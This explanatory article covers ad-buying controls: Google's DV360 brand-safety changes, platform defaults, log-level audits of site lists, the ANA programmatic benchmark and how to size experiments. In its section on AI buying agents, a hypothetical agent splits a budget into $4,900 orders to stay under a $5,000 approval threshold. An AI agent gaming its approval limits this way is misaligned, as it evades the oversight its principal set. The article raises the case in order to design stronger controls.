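| Plane crashes | Transportation accidents | Sensitive news theme | Also blocks crime, natural disasters and commentary on disputed issues |
| Gambling | Gambling | No mode or theme names it | Ads can run there |

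Google didn't provide a list matching the old categories to the new settings. Before the change, Rijo argued that a buyer whose contract bans one kind of content would end up blocking either more than the contract requires or less. The airline does both, because it loses much of the day's news to avoid crash coverage and can't exclude gambling with these settings. Alcohol and tobacco also used to have their own boxes, and neither has a theme now.

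A few sensitive categories may remain. Google's help page makes an exception only for content it has not yet rated, but its notice to developers withdraws "the majority" of sensitive categories without listing the rest (Rijo, 2026, *Google cuts two DV360 brand safety exclusion controls on October 1*). A trader has to open the account to see which ones remain.

The airline can still try other ways to keep its ads off gambling pages. It can exclude individual sites or words such as "casino", though keyword lists are error-prone. It can also pay a verification vendor. DoubleVerify offers more than 20 categories inside Google's DSP, while Integral Ad Science's gambling filter covers only mobile apps. The DSP supports no outside vendor for audio ads, and Google's own audio ratings apply to the app or site, not the programme. The airline therefore cannot refuse an individual podcast episode about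 betting unless somebody finds it first.

The old boxes were less reliable than they looked, however. According to Google's *Sensitive categories in Display & Video 360 brand safety targeting*, recent events could take several days to become blockable, so the accident box may have had little effect on the morning after a crash, when the airline most needed it. The system also failed if a bid request contained the wrong address or if a page changed after the bid.

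Google said the change would make protection more consistent, by applying the machine-learning system it uses on YouTube, and reduce duplicate settings. The settings did overlap in 2019, when Rijo (2026), in *Explaining sensitive categories*, counts three overlapping sets of labels across Google's ad products, with 16, nine and six entries. It is less certain that the protection is as good on television, because the Media Rating Council, which accredits advertising measurement in the United States, has accredited the inventory modes for YouTube on computers and phones but not on television screens.

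Buyers used to be able to set categories for one line item, but modes and themes now apply to the whole advertiser, as Google's *Coming soon* had announced. If the airline chooses "Limited" to protect its holiday campaign, that setting also applies to its recruitment ads. Buyers can still apply keywords, site lists and outside vendors to a single line item.

A buyer can exempt chosen private deals from the modes and themes, which helps when a strict setting stops a guaranteed order from delivering. But the exemption removes every mode and theme limit at once, so an airline that wants only to relax the swearing rule for a sports deal also drops its ban on politics for that deal. For YouTube sponsorships, the software automatically ignores theme exclusions and loosens a "Limited" setting to "Moderate".

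### Settings that are on unless the buyer objects

The airline's trader had to act before 1 October to keep any protection of this kind beyond Google's basic standards. Google provided no migration tool, and it had warned in its June plan that ads would run without restrictions for advertisers who didn't move to the new controls. The default mode, "Maximum", is the loosest, so an advertiser that ignored the notices could end up with it without choosing it. Agencies that set exclusions in bulk through the API couldn't delay the change by staying on an older version, because Google applied it to all versions.

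Default settings determine what the software buys for advertisers who never change them. In Performance Max, every channel's priority starts at "High", which has the same effect as setting no priorities. If an advertiser uploads no video, Google makes one from the advertiser's pictures, text and product listings, and a customer who clicks may land on a page for a different product from the one in the video. Google suggests limiting the products in each group of ads to prevent this.

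Google currently favours search ads in ordinary Search campaigns that also allow the Display Network. In February 2027 it will end that arrangement and start both networks at the same high priority, so an advertiser that does nothing could see money move from Search to Display. Google advises advertisers who want to keep roughly the current arrangement to set Display to low priority with a 50% limit, and it plans to offer a one-click option for this. The 50% figure isn't advice on how much Display is worth buying.

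Meta doesn't turn a firm age limit into a suggestion without someone's agreement, at least for advertisers who use its API. Since version 23.0 of the API, new ad sets use Advantage+ audience automatically if the advertiser leaves age, gender and interests open or has already allowed Meta to go beyond them. If the advertiser enters ages 30 to 50 as firm limits and doesn't say whether to use the feature, the system returns an error until the advertiser chooses. Existing ad sets keep their setting when someone edits them.

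Publicis's complaints about The Trade Desk also involved consent, citing tools that clients had allegedly never agreed to and a DSP fee applied to other charges. At a hypothetical rate of 15%, a client that spends $10,000 on ads and $1,000 on data would pay a fee of $1,500 if it applied only to the ads and $1,650 if it applied to both.

The Trade Desk disputes the complaints. Omnicom's finding of no problems doesn't settle them, because the two agency groups may have had different contracts or set up campaigns differently. A record that a campaign used a tool also doesn't show whether the client wanted it, because if a paid feature is on by default, a trader who overlooks it leaves the same record as one who chose it. An advertiser can avoid this dispute by requiring in its contracts that a named person approve any paid feature before it runs, and by asking for each fee on a separate line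 of the invoice.

### When the seller writes the menu

Advertisers who dislike a platform's settings have few other platforms to choose from. According to Forrester's *The Next Wave*, Amazon, Google and The Trade Desk hold nearly 90% of the market for platforms that buy across many kinds of media. Google and Amazon also sell their own ad space.

This ownership gives Google an interest in which limits advertisers can set. It keeps the whole price of an ad on Search or YouTube's home page but shares the money when an ad runs on a partner's site. Its new channel settings let an advertiser restrict the partner networks but keep Google's own channels in one block. Google may have a technical reason for this grouping, since its software moves money between those channels to follow the same customer. It is also running a small test of finer settings. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Channel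 Settings Prioritization Slider (Alpha Test)* reports that the settings screen in that test carries a warning that adjusting them "will directly impact your performance".

The budget is the one limit that nobody disputes, but the seller still recommends amounts. When an advertiser sets up a Performance Max campaign, Google may show up to three recommended daily budgets. It describes the lowest as the minimum and says a higher one will make the campaign more effective. A forecast of extra orders may well be accurate, but the advertiser still has to work out whether they earn more than they cost.

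Google added most of the limits that advertisers had asked for in Performance Max, including one that lets them cut off a partner network entirely. This suggests that sellers do not always refuse to give buyers control. But the changes took years, and advertisers spent money without those limits in the meantime. The Display & Video 360 change reduced buyers' control, and a buyer who had written "no gambling" into a contract had no say in it.

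### Buying through agents

AI agents could let a buyer state its own limits instead of picking from a platform's list. These agents are software that takes an instruction in ordinary language and carries out the steps itself, such as comparing offers and placing orders. Forrester expects them to make a DSP's central screen unnecessary because they can deal with many publishers at once.

A buyer's agent and a seller's systems need a common format to trade with each other. A group of ad-tech companies including Scope3, Yahoo and PubMatic launched one for orders, the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), in October 2025. A buyer's agent can send a written brief and receive packages of ad space with prices. It can then place an order with a budget and dates, change it, and collect delivery figures. A seller can hold the order until a person approves it.

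The IAB Tech Lab's Agentic RTB Framework, published for comment in November 2025, lets an exchange or a DSP run another company's program inside its own servers, so that the program can act during the auction, for example by adding a deal or adjusting a bid. An agent that had to send a message across the internet and wait for a language model would miss most auctions.

The difference between a rule and a hint matters more here than in Performance Max, because the buyer can write anything it likes. Suppose the boot shop gives an agent $30,000, a list of 300 permitted sites and an instruction to ask before placing any order above $5,000. The agent places six orders of $4,900 each, spending $29,400 without having to ask. The shop should have applied the threshold to the running total and set a separate limit on spending with any one seller.

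The site list has the same weakness if it exists only in the written brief. A language model may overlook a line, or accept a package that includes other sites because the seller's description sounded suitable. If the shop also attaches the list to its campaign in a DSP, the DSP blocks the other sites whatever the agent has agreed to. When an agent buys directly from publishers, no DSP is involved, so the shop must rely on the seller's software to apply the list or use a separate program to check each order against it before the order goes out. The budget also needs a limit set in the payment account, where the agent can't raise it.

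Approval steps work only if the person can judge what they are approving. A request that reads "Order 14, $4,900, outdoor package" is easy to approve without scrutiny. Listing the sites, the price per thousand impressions and the change from the previous order helps the approver spot a reason to refuse. If the agent sends 200 requests a day, few people will read them closely, so requiring approval only for unusual orders is likely to catch more mistakes.

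Published results so far, such as Optable's 30-minute campaign set-up, are mostly about the time agents save. Neither Optable's account nor Magnite's shows what happens when an agent reaches one of its limits.

A useful test would give an agent and a trader the same brief, budget and site list, and randomly assign regions to each. It would compare prices and sales, and count how often each broke an instruction. The brief should include at least one order that the rules forbid, such as a cheap package with two sites that aren't on the list. Otherwise, the agent could finish the campaign without showing whether it would refuse a forbidden offer.

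## Checking whether the limits were obeyed and made a difference

A trial like this can show whether an agent keeps to its limits before it spends much money. For a campaign that has already run, the evidence is in log-level data. The DSP's summary report isn't enough because it uses the same information the DSP used to bid, so if a bid request listed the wrong site, the report will too. An audit compares the DSP's records with other companies' records of the same impressions. The audit can show whether the software enforced a control, but finding out whether the control improved results requires an experiment.

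### Getting the records

Three kinds of company hold useful logs. The DSP records the impressions it bought, with the site, exchange, seller account and price of each. The verification vendor records what its code found once the ad loaded. The SSP records the sale from the publisher's side.

Advertisers often can't get these logs. Some don't own the data their budgets generate, and others have contracts that don't provide for it, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Releases Its Second Transparency Report*. Only three DSPs took part in the ANA's 2023 study: Adform, Adobe and one that stayed anonymous. In the third quarter of 2025, 39 advertisers had enrolled in the ANA's benchmark, but suppliers had released data for only 21 of them. The ANA originally planned to study the big closed platforms too, but began with the open web because it could get data there. This kind of audit therefore misses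 much of the money that platforms like Google and Meta spend on an advertiser's behalf.

Buyers can most easily get access to log-level data before they spend any money. The agency Mindgruve planned to require log-level data in its contracts with SSPs for 2026, according to Digiday's *‘We just did the math’*. It had already stopped working with one SSP that refused to share impression-level data. ANA (2025) reported that half of the benchmark's participants had direct contracts with their suppliers by late 2025.

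An advertiser can sometimes work around a missing log. At the same Digiday conference, one advertising executive described a 65% gap between the team's bid and what the publisher received. The team knew the publisher's figure and the DSP's charges, and the SSP was the only other intermediary, so the team concluded that the SSP had taken the rest. For example, if the bid were $10 and the DSP charged $2, the publisher would get $3.50 and the SSP would keep $4.50. The subtraction works only when a single company's fee is unknown.

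Fiducia, which processes the benchmark's data, asks each vendor for a new file every 24 hours. It keeps the time, campaign, site or app, ad, exchange, seller account, costs, device and type of auction for each impression. To check private deals and frequency caps, an auditor also needs the deal ID and the viewer's identifier. The advertiser has to supply a dated copy of its own settings, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a site was on the list on the day an ad ran there.

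### Matching the records and counting breaches

Next, the auditor joins the files so that each impression has one row. The DSP gives every impression an identifier and passes it to the vendor's code inside the ad, so the DSP's and the vendor's logs both contain it. The DSP and the SSP share an identifier from the auction. Companies name and format their fields differently, so Fiducia maintains a separate converter for each supplier. The auditor can then count breaches of each control.

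| Control | What to count | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site list | Impressions on a site that was off the list at that moment, according to either the DSP's log or the vendor's | Pages that the vendor's code couldn't read |
| Private deal | Impressions under the deal ID that ran outside the agreed sites or at the wrong price | Slots that the publisher promised and never offered |
| Supply path | Impressions from a blocked exchange or seller account, at any point in the chain | Companies that handled the request without taking a share |
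| Frequency cap | Impressions above the limit for one identifier, added up across all DSPs | Repeat showings to a person with several identifiers |

On connected TV (CTV), a count may show which app an ad ran in but not which program. "You don't know what episodes you ran on," one executive said at Digiday's conference.

The auditor then sorts the breaches by line item, seller account and date, because breaches with one cause usually cluster. If they all come from one line item, someone probably set it up wrongly. Breaches spread across many line items but confined to one seller account suggest that the seller is sending false information.

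### Twenty million impressions

Suppose a coffee company pays $100,000 for 20 million impressions at a $5 CPM, using a list of 2,000 sites. The DSP's log shows 70,000 impressions on unlisted sites. The verification vendor's records match 18 million of the impressions. In 30,000 of these, the bid request named a listed site but the ad loaded on an unlisted one. Together, these 100,000 impressions make up 0.5% of the campaign and cost $500.

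| Impressions | Cost | What the logs show | Likely cause | Who might refund it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | $320 | One line item, three days old | The trader forgot to attach the list | The agency, if its contract covers such errors |
| 30,000 | $150 | Two seller accounts at one exchange | The requests named the wrong site | The sellers, through the exchange |
| 6,000 | $30 | One site, within four hours of its removal from the list | The change took time to reach the DSP's servers | Probably nobody |

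To claim the $150, the company would send the exchange the identifiers of the 30,000 impressions, the declared site and actual page for each, its site list from that day, and the contract clause that limits payment to listed sites. The exchange can use the identifiers to find the same auctions in its own log, which it couldn't do if the company sent only a percentage.

A refund of at most $500 wouldn't pay for the audit. But the new line item had bought 80,000 impressions in three days, and four out of five were off the list. At that rate it would waste about $39,000 in a year. This problem doesn't show in the campaign-wide breach rate of 0.5%, so the company should also calculate the rate for each line item and seller.

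The 0.5% is also a minimum, because the vendor has no record of the other 2 million impressions. If false addresses were as common among them as among the matched impressions, there would be about 3,300 more breaches. The true number could be much higher, since a seller that lies about its site has a reason to stop the vendor's code from running.

### Money that auditors couldn't trace

Britain's ISBA and the accounting firm PwC used records of this kind to trace money from advertisers towards publishers. Digiday reported that the share of programmatic spending their auditors could not account for fell from 15% to 3%, partly because of better access to log-level data.

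Unexplained money is what remains after auditors account for the publishers' income and every fee they can document. It may include hidden commissions, but it can also result from a missing log file or from two systems that count a day in different time zones, so it isn't necessarily stolen. The fall therefore shows that auditors could see more, not that intermediaries took less, since a fee that was hidden in one audit may be documented in the next.

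Log-level data has reduced that gap, but another remains because buyers can't check whether some of their ads ran where they should have. In the third quarter of 2026, 19.1% of spending in the ANA's benchmark went to ads that nobody could measure, more than went to invalid traffic, ads off the screen and made-for-advertising (MFA) sites combined.

### How the ANA ranks advertisers

The benchmark does this matching every quarter for advertisers that volunteer and can get their data. In the first quarter of 2026, 86 advertisers had enrolled and 66 supplied data. The third-quarter edition covered 102 advertisers, $175.5 million and 23.1 billion impressions.

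For each advertiser, Fiducia starts with total spending and deducts fees, invalid traffic, unmeasurable ads, non-viewable ads and MFA sites, in that order, counting each loss only once. In the third quarter of 2026, the average dollar lost 28.5 cents to fees, 0.1 to invalid traffic, 19.1 to unmeasurable ads, 8.9 to non-viewable ads and 0.4 to MFA sites, leaving 43.1 cents. The ANA ranks advertisers by what is left and splits them into a top and bottom half.

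Ranking by outcome creates a gap between the halves even if everyone buys ads in the same way. If 100 advertisers follow identical rules and their scores differ only by luck, the better half will still have a higher average, and the halves will probably differ in some setting too. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the two averages is about 1.6 standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Fiducia reported a gap of 23.6 points in the third quarter, the widest in seven quarters, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15 points. The gap can also widen when a more varied group joins, even if no advertiser has improved or slipped.

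How a company is billed for audience data also affects its ranking. The benchmark deducts the cost of data bought through the advertiser's DSP but not agency fees, so a company whose agency includes the data in its fee would rank higher than an otherwise identical company that buys it through its DSP.

The quality tests don't measure sales either. TAG (2026) found that AI slop scores well on them, so an advertiser could move up the ranking by buying more of it.

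### The ranking that turned over in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, the better half bought ads on about half as many sites and apps as the worse half and paid less for them. By the third quarter, the better half was buying on more sites and apps than the worse half and paying more.

| Better half / worse half | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending left after deductions | 54.0% / 32.1% | 52.3% / 31.1% | 53.2% / 29.6% |
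| Sites and apps | 32,998 / 67,049 | Better half used about 19,000 fewer | 63,420 / 37,653 |
| Average CPM | $5.45 / $7.40 | $7.90 / $6.55 | $9.12 / $6.75 |
| Fees, as a share of spending | 27.1% / 29.5% | Not in the announcement | 22.2% / 34.2% |

After the first quarter, the ANA listed using fewer sites among the "deliberate choices" that produce better results. It also concluded that better quality lowers prices. In its press release (ANA, 2026), it described the gap between the halves as increasingly structural. By the next quarter the price pattern had reversed, and the better half paid $1.35 more per thousand impressions than the other half. The pattern in site numbers lasted one quarter longer.

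The cause of the gap also changed. In the first quarter, fees accounted for 2.4 of the 21.9 points and media quality for nearly all the rest, so the ANA called it a quality gap. In the third quarter, fees accounted for 12 of the 23.6 points. Digiday reports that DSP charges drove the increase in fees across the market.

The group of advertisers changed, which explains part of this. If the first- and third-quarter figures both count advertisers that supplied data, at least 36 of the 102 in the third quarter were new. Total spending rose by only $15.5 million, so the newcomers were probably small. Small advertisers buy fewer impressions, so they tend to appear on fewer sites even with the same settings, and they have less bargaining power over fees.

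Suppose that 36 newcomers had joined at the bottom of the first-quarter ranking, each using 25,000 sites, and that no other advertiser had changed anything. Eighteen members of the old worse half would have moved into the better half. The better half would then have averaged about 45,000 sites and the worse half about 37,000. The newcomers alone would have reversed the order. But the better half would also have kept a smaller share of its spending, about 46% or a little more, whereas it actually kept 53.2%. So some of the original members must have improved, or some of the newcomers must have started near the top.

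More television could well explain the prices, but it explains the sites poorly. A thousand ads cost about $20 on CTV and roughly $4 on the web, so an advertiser that buys more television pays more on average. But CTV's share of all spending fell from 47.5% in the first quarter to 41.6% in the second and stayed there in the third. It may matter more which half of the advertisers bought the television. In the third quarter of 2025, television pulled scores down, and leaving CTV out raised the market's score from 39.0% to 47.1%. A year later, 53.6% of CTV spending passed the ANA's tests after fees, compared with 43.1% of all spending. Advertisers that bought a lot of television may therefore have moved from the worse half to the better one, raising the better half's average price.

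But television ads run on few apps. In the ANA report for the third quarter of 2025, the median advertiser used 857 television apps, compared with about 26,000 websites and mobile apps. A half that bought more television should therefore use fewer sites, but the better half's count nearly doubled.

A few advertisers whose ads ran on very large numbers of sites could account for that rise. If the published counts are averages, two advertisers with 800,000 sites each, the number General Motors once found in its own campaigns, would add about 30,000 to the average of a half with 51 members. That is close to the better half's rise of 30,422. Fiducia uses medians for most of the benchmark's detailed figures, and median site counts would settle the question.

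Digiday reports that the $2.37 price gap between the halves narrowed to $1.06 after adjustment for quality, but doesn't say which half then paid more. Dividing each half's CPM by the share of its media spending that passed the tests gives roughly $13 per thousand good ads for the better half and $15 for the worse. So the better half probably paid less for each good ad, even though its ordinary CPM was higher.

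### What is left of the advice to shorten lists

The ANA's advice to use fewer sites rests partly on this comparison, which can't support it. The third quarter doesn't show that longer lists work better, either. The same ranking gave opposite results within six months, so something other than the number of sites probably explains them.

The number of sites is a weak measure, as the General Motors figures showed. MediaPost reported that the median advertiser's count rose from 22,654 in the ANA's 2024 benchmark to 53,799 in the first quarter of 2025, while 90.3% of ads ran on the 3,000 largest sites.

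Inclusion lists are still useful for keeping out unexamined sites. A vetted list of 10,000 sites protects a brand better than an unvetted list of the 2,000 largest. Each advertiser would need to test the ANA's claim that a tighter list also lowers prices or improves results.

### Why spending on MFA sites fell

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites took 15% of spending in the ANA's 2023 study and 0.4% in the third quarter of 2026. The two figures measure different things, as do several of those in between.

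| Period | MFA share of spending | How it was calculated |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to January 2023 | 15.0% | Average of 21 advertisers |
| April to September 2024 | 6.2% | Average of 21 advertisers |
| November 2024 to March 2025 | 2.3% | Median of 23 advertisers |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8% | Median of 21 advertisers |
| Q3 2025 | 0.39% | Median of 21 advertisers |
| Q1 2026 | 1.1% | What was left after the other deductions |
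| Q2 2026 | 1.3% | What was left after the other deductions |
| Q3 2026 | 0.4% | What was left after the other deductions |

The first two rows come from a comparison by Fiducia. A median also doesn't show the worst cases. In the second quarter of 2025, when the median was 0.8%, some advertisers still put up to 28.7% of their money into MFA sites, according to Digiday's *$26.8 billion still wasted in programmatic despite MFA crackdown*. Figures for the same period can also differ by method. MediaPost gave 0.4% for the early 2025 benchmark, when the median was 2.3%.

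The 2026 figures understate MFA spending because Fiducia deducts it last. An off-screen ad on an MFA site, for example, counts as a loss of viewability rather than as MFA. In the third quarter of 2026, only 43.5% of spending was left before the MFA deduction of 0.4 points, which is 0.9% of that remainder. If MFA sites were equally common among the money already deducted, they took about 0.9% of all spending. The 2023 study covered the open web without CTV. Excluding CTV from the 2026 total, and assuming it has no MFA, raises the estimate to about 1.6%. Even on that rough basis, MFA's share fell by about nine-tenths.

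Buyers' site lists deserve some of the credit for the fall in MFA share. Between the 2023 study and the 2024 benchmark, the average advertiser cut its sites from 44,000 to 22,634 and its MFA share fell from 15% to 6.2%, as one would expect if companies had followed the ANA's advice. The ANA credits inclusion lists and better detection of MFA sites. But in early 2025 the site count more than doubled while the MFA share kept falling. Shorter lists can't explain that part of the drop, though exclusion lists of known MFA sites could. The ANA's other main advice, to use five to seven SSPs, can't have done much for its participants, because their median number of SSPs rose from 17 to 20 between the second and third quarters of 2025.

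Exchanges could have produced the same result by dropping MFA sites, which would protect even buyers without a list. They can't have dropped them all, because one advertiser still put 28.7% of its money there in 2025. Logs could separate the two causes. If an exchange has dropped a site, the DSP stops receiving requests for it from that exchange. If buyers have blocked the site, the requests keep coming and the DSP rejects them. The benchmark's published figures cover only purchases, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

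The sample changed too. Sellers of ad technology complained that the 2023 study drew on less sophisticated advertisers, although the 17 of 21 participants that the ANA later named included Shell, Dell and Nissan. Today's participants have fought to get their data and receive daily reports on their own waste, so they probably avoid MFA sites better than the average advertiser. Comparing the two groups therefore exaggerates how much the whole market has improved.

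Finally, the benchmark counts only sites that DeepSee, its supplier of MFA data, has already classified as MFA, so, like an exclusion list, it misses new MFA sites until they are classified.

### Testing a control on half the audience

Suppose the coffee company's audit finds that its DSP enforced the site list, and the company now wants to know whether the list increases sales. It can repeat the bicycle retailer's test with people instead of regions, applying the list to a random half of its audience. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, even in ways that nobody measures, so any difference in orders comes from the list or from chance.

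The fewer people order, the more people the test needs to rule out chance:

people per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the share of people who order when the list isn't used, and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from two common standards, a 5% significance level (the chance that a list with no effect appears to have one) and 80% power (the chance of detecting a difference as large as d).

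If 0.2% of people order, a 10% change is 0.02 percentage points. The formula gives 16 × 0.002 × 0.998 ÷ 0.0002², or about 800,000 people in each group. One group would place about 1,600 orders and the other 1,760. Chance typically makes two such counts differ by about 58, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of 160. At five ads per person and a $5 CPM, advertising to all 1.6 million people would cost $40,000.

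| Change in orders | People per group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 |
| 10% | 800,000 |
| 5% | 3.2 million |
| 2% | 20 million |

A 10% change is a lot to expect from a site list. If the whole campaign raises orders by 10%, a list that makes the ads a fifth more effective raises orders by about another 2%, and detecting that difference would take 40 million people.

Testing whether the list constrains spending costs much less than a sales test. The company calculates what share of spending in the group without the list went to unlisted sites. If the share is 3%, the list can shift only about 3% of the budget, and a sales test would almost certainly find nothing. If it is 40%, a sales test may be worth paying for.

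An advertiser can also measure something more common than an order, such as adding a product to an online basket. If 2% of people do that, detecting a 10% relative change in the rate takes about 80,000 people per group. But the measure has to rise and fall with sales, and clicks and viewability often don't.

The company should compare everyone it assigned to each group, including people who never saw an ad. The list changes who sees the ads, so looking only at those who saw them would mean comparing two different kinds of people. The company also needs a separate budget for each group, because with a shared budget the software would move money to whichever group was cheaper and make the comparison invalid.

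Splitting by browser or device identifier is easy, but one person can end up in both groups, as could happen at BuildDirect. Splitting by region avoids most of this overlap and lets the company count sales in shops. But people in one region share the same weather, local rivals and shop opening times, so testing 800,000 of them gives less information than testing 800,000 people drawn from the whole country. A regional test therefore needs more people, and it helps to pair regions with similar past sales before choosing which region in each pair gets the list.

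To test a frequency cap as well, the company can divide the audience into four groups: list only, cap only, both and neither. Everyone then counts towards both comparisons, so testing both limits takes hardly more people than testing one. Finding out whether the list works better with the cap than without it would take far more people.

### How little has been published

Published experiments of this kind seem to be rare, and an advertiser that pays for a good test has little reason to share the result with competitors. The best evidence is on frequency caps, which Sahni and colleagues assigned at random at BuildDirect. For site lists, General Motors' trial of two lists comes closest, but the public account includes no figures. The dispute over OpenPath has produced estimates and anonymous complaints, but no public comparison of regions.

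Success stories from companies that sell measurement are easier to find. In its announcement for the second quarter of 2026, Fiducia reports that Kimberly-Clark cut the cost of a thousand good ads by 31.4% and got 45.7% more good ads per dollar. These figures describe the same result, since paying 31.4% less per ad buys about 46% more ads for the same money. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison group or how long the improvement took. Prices can move by more than that on their own. Across the benchmark, the cost of a thousand good ads fell 49%, from $12.77 in the last quarter of 2025 to $6.47 in the first quarter of 2026, so a company that began a new buying policy in December could have halved its cost by March even if the policy had no effect.

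Fiducia also estimates what each advertiser could save. It ranks every combination of campaign, exchange, seller and publisher by the cost of a good ad, then calculates the savings from moving the worst third of spending to the other combinations. The estimate assumes that prices stay the same, but Fiducia warns that they may rise as money moves. An advertiser could test this by making the change in only half of its regions.
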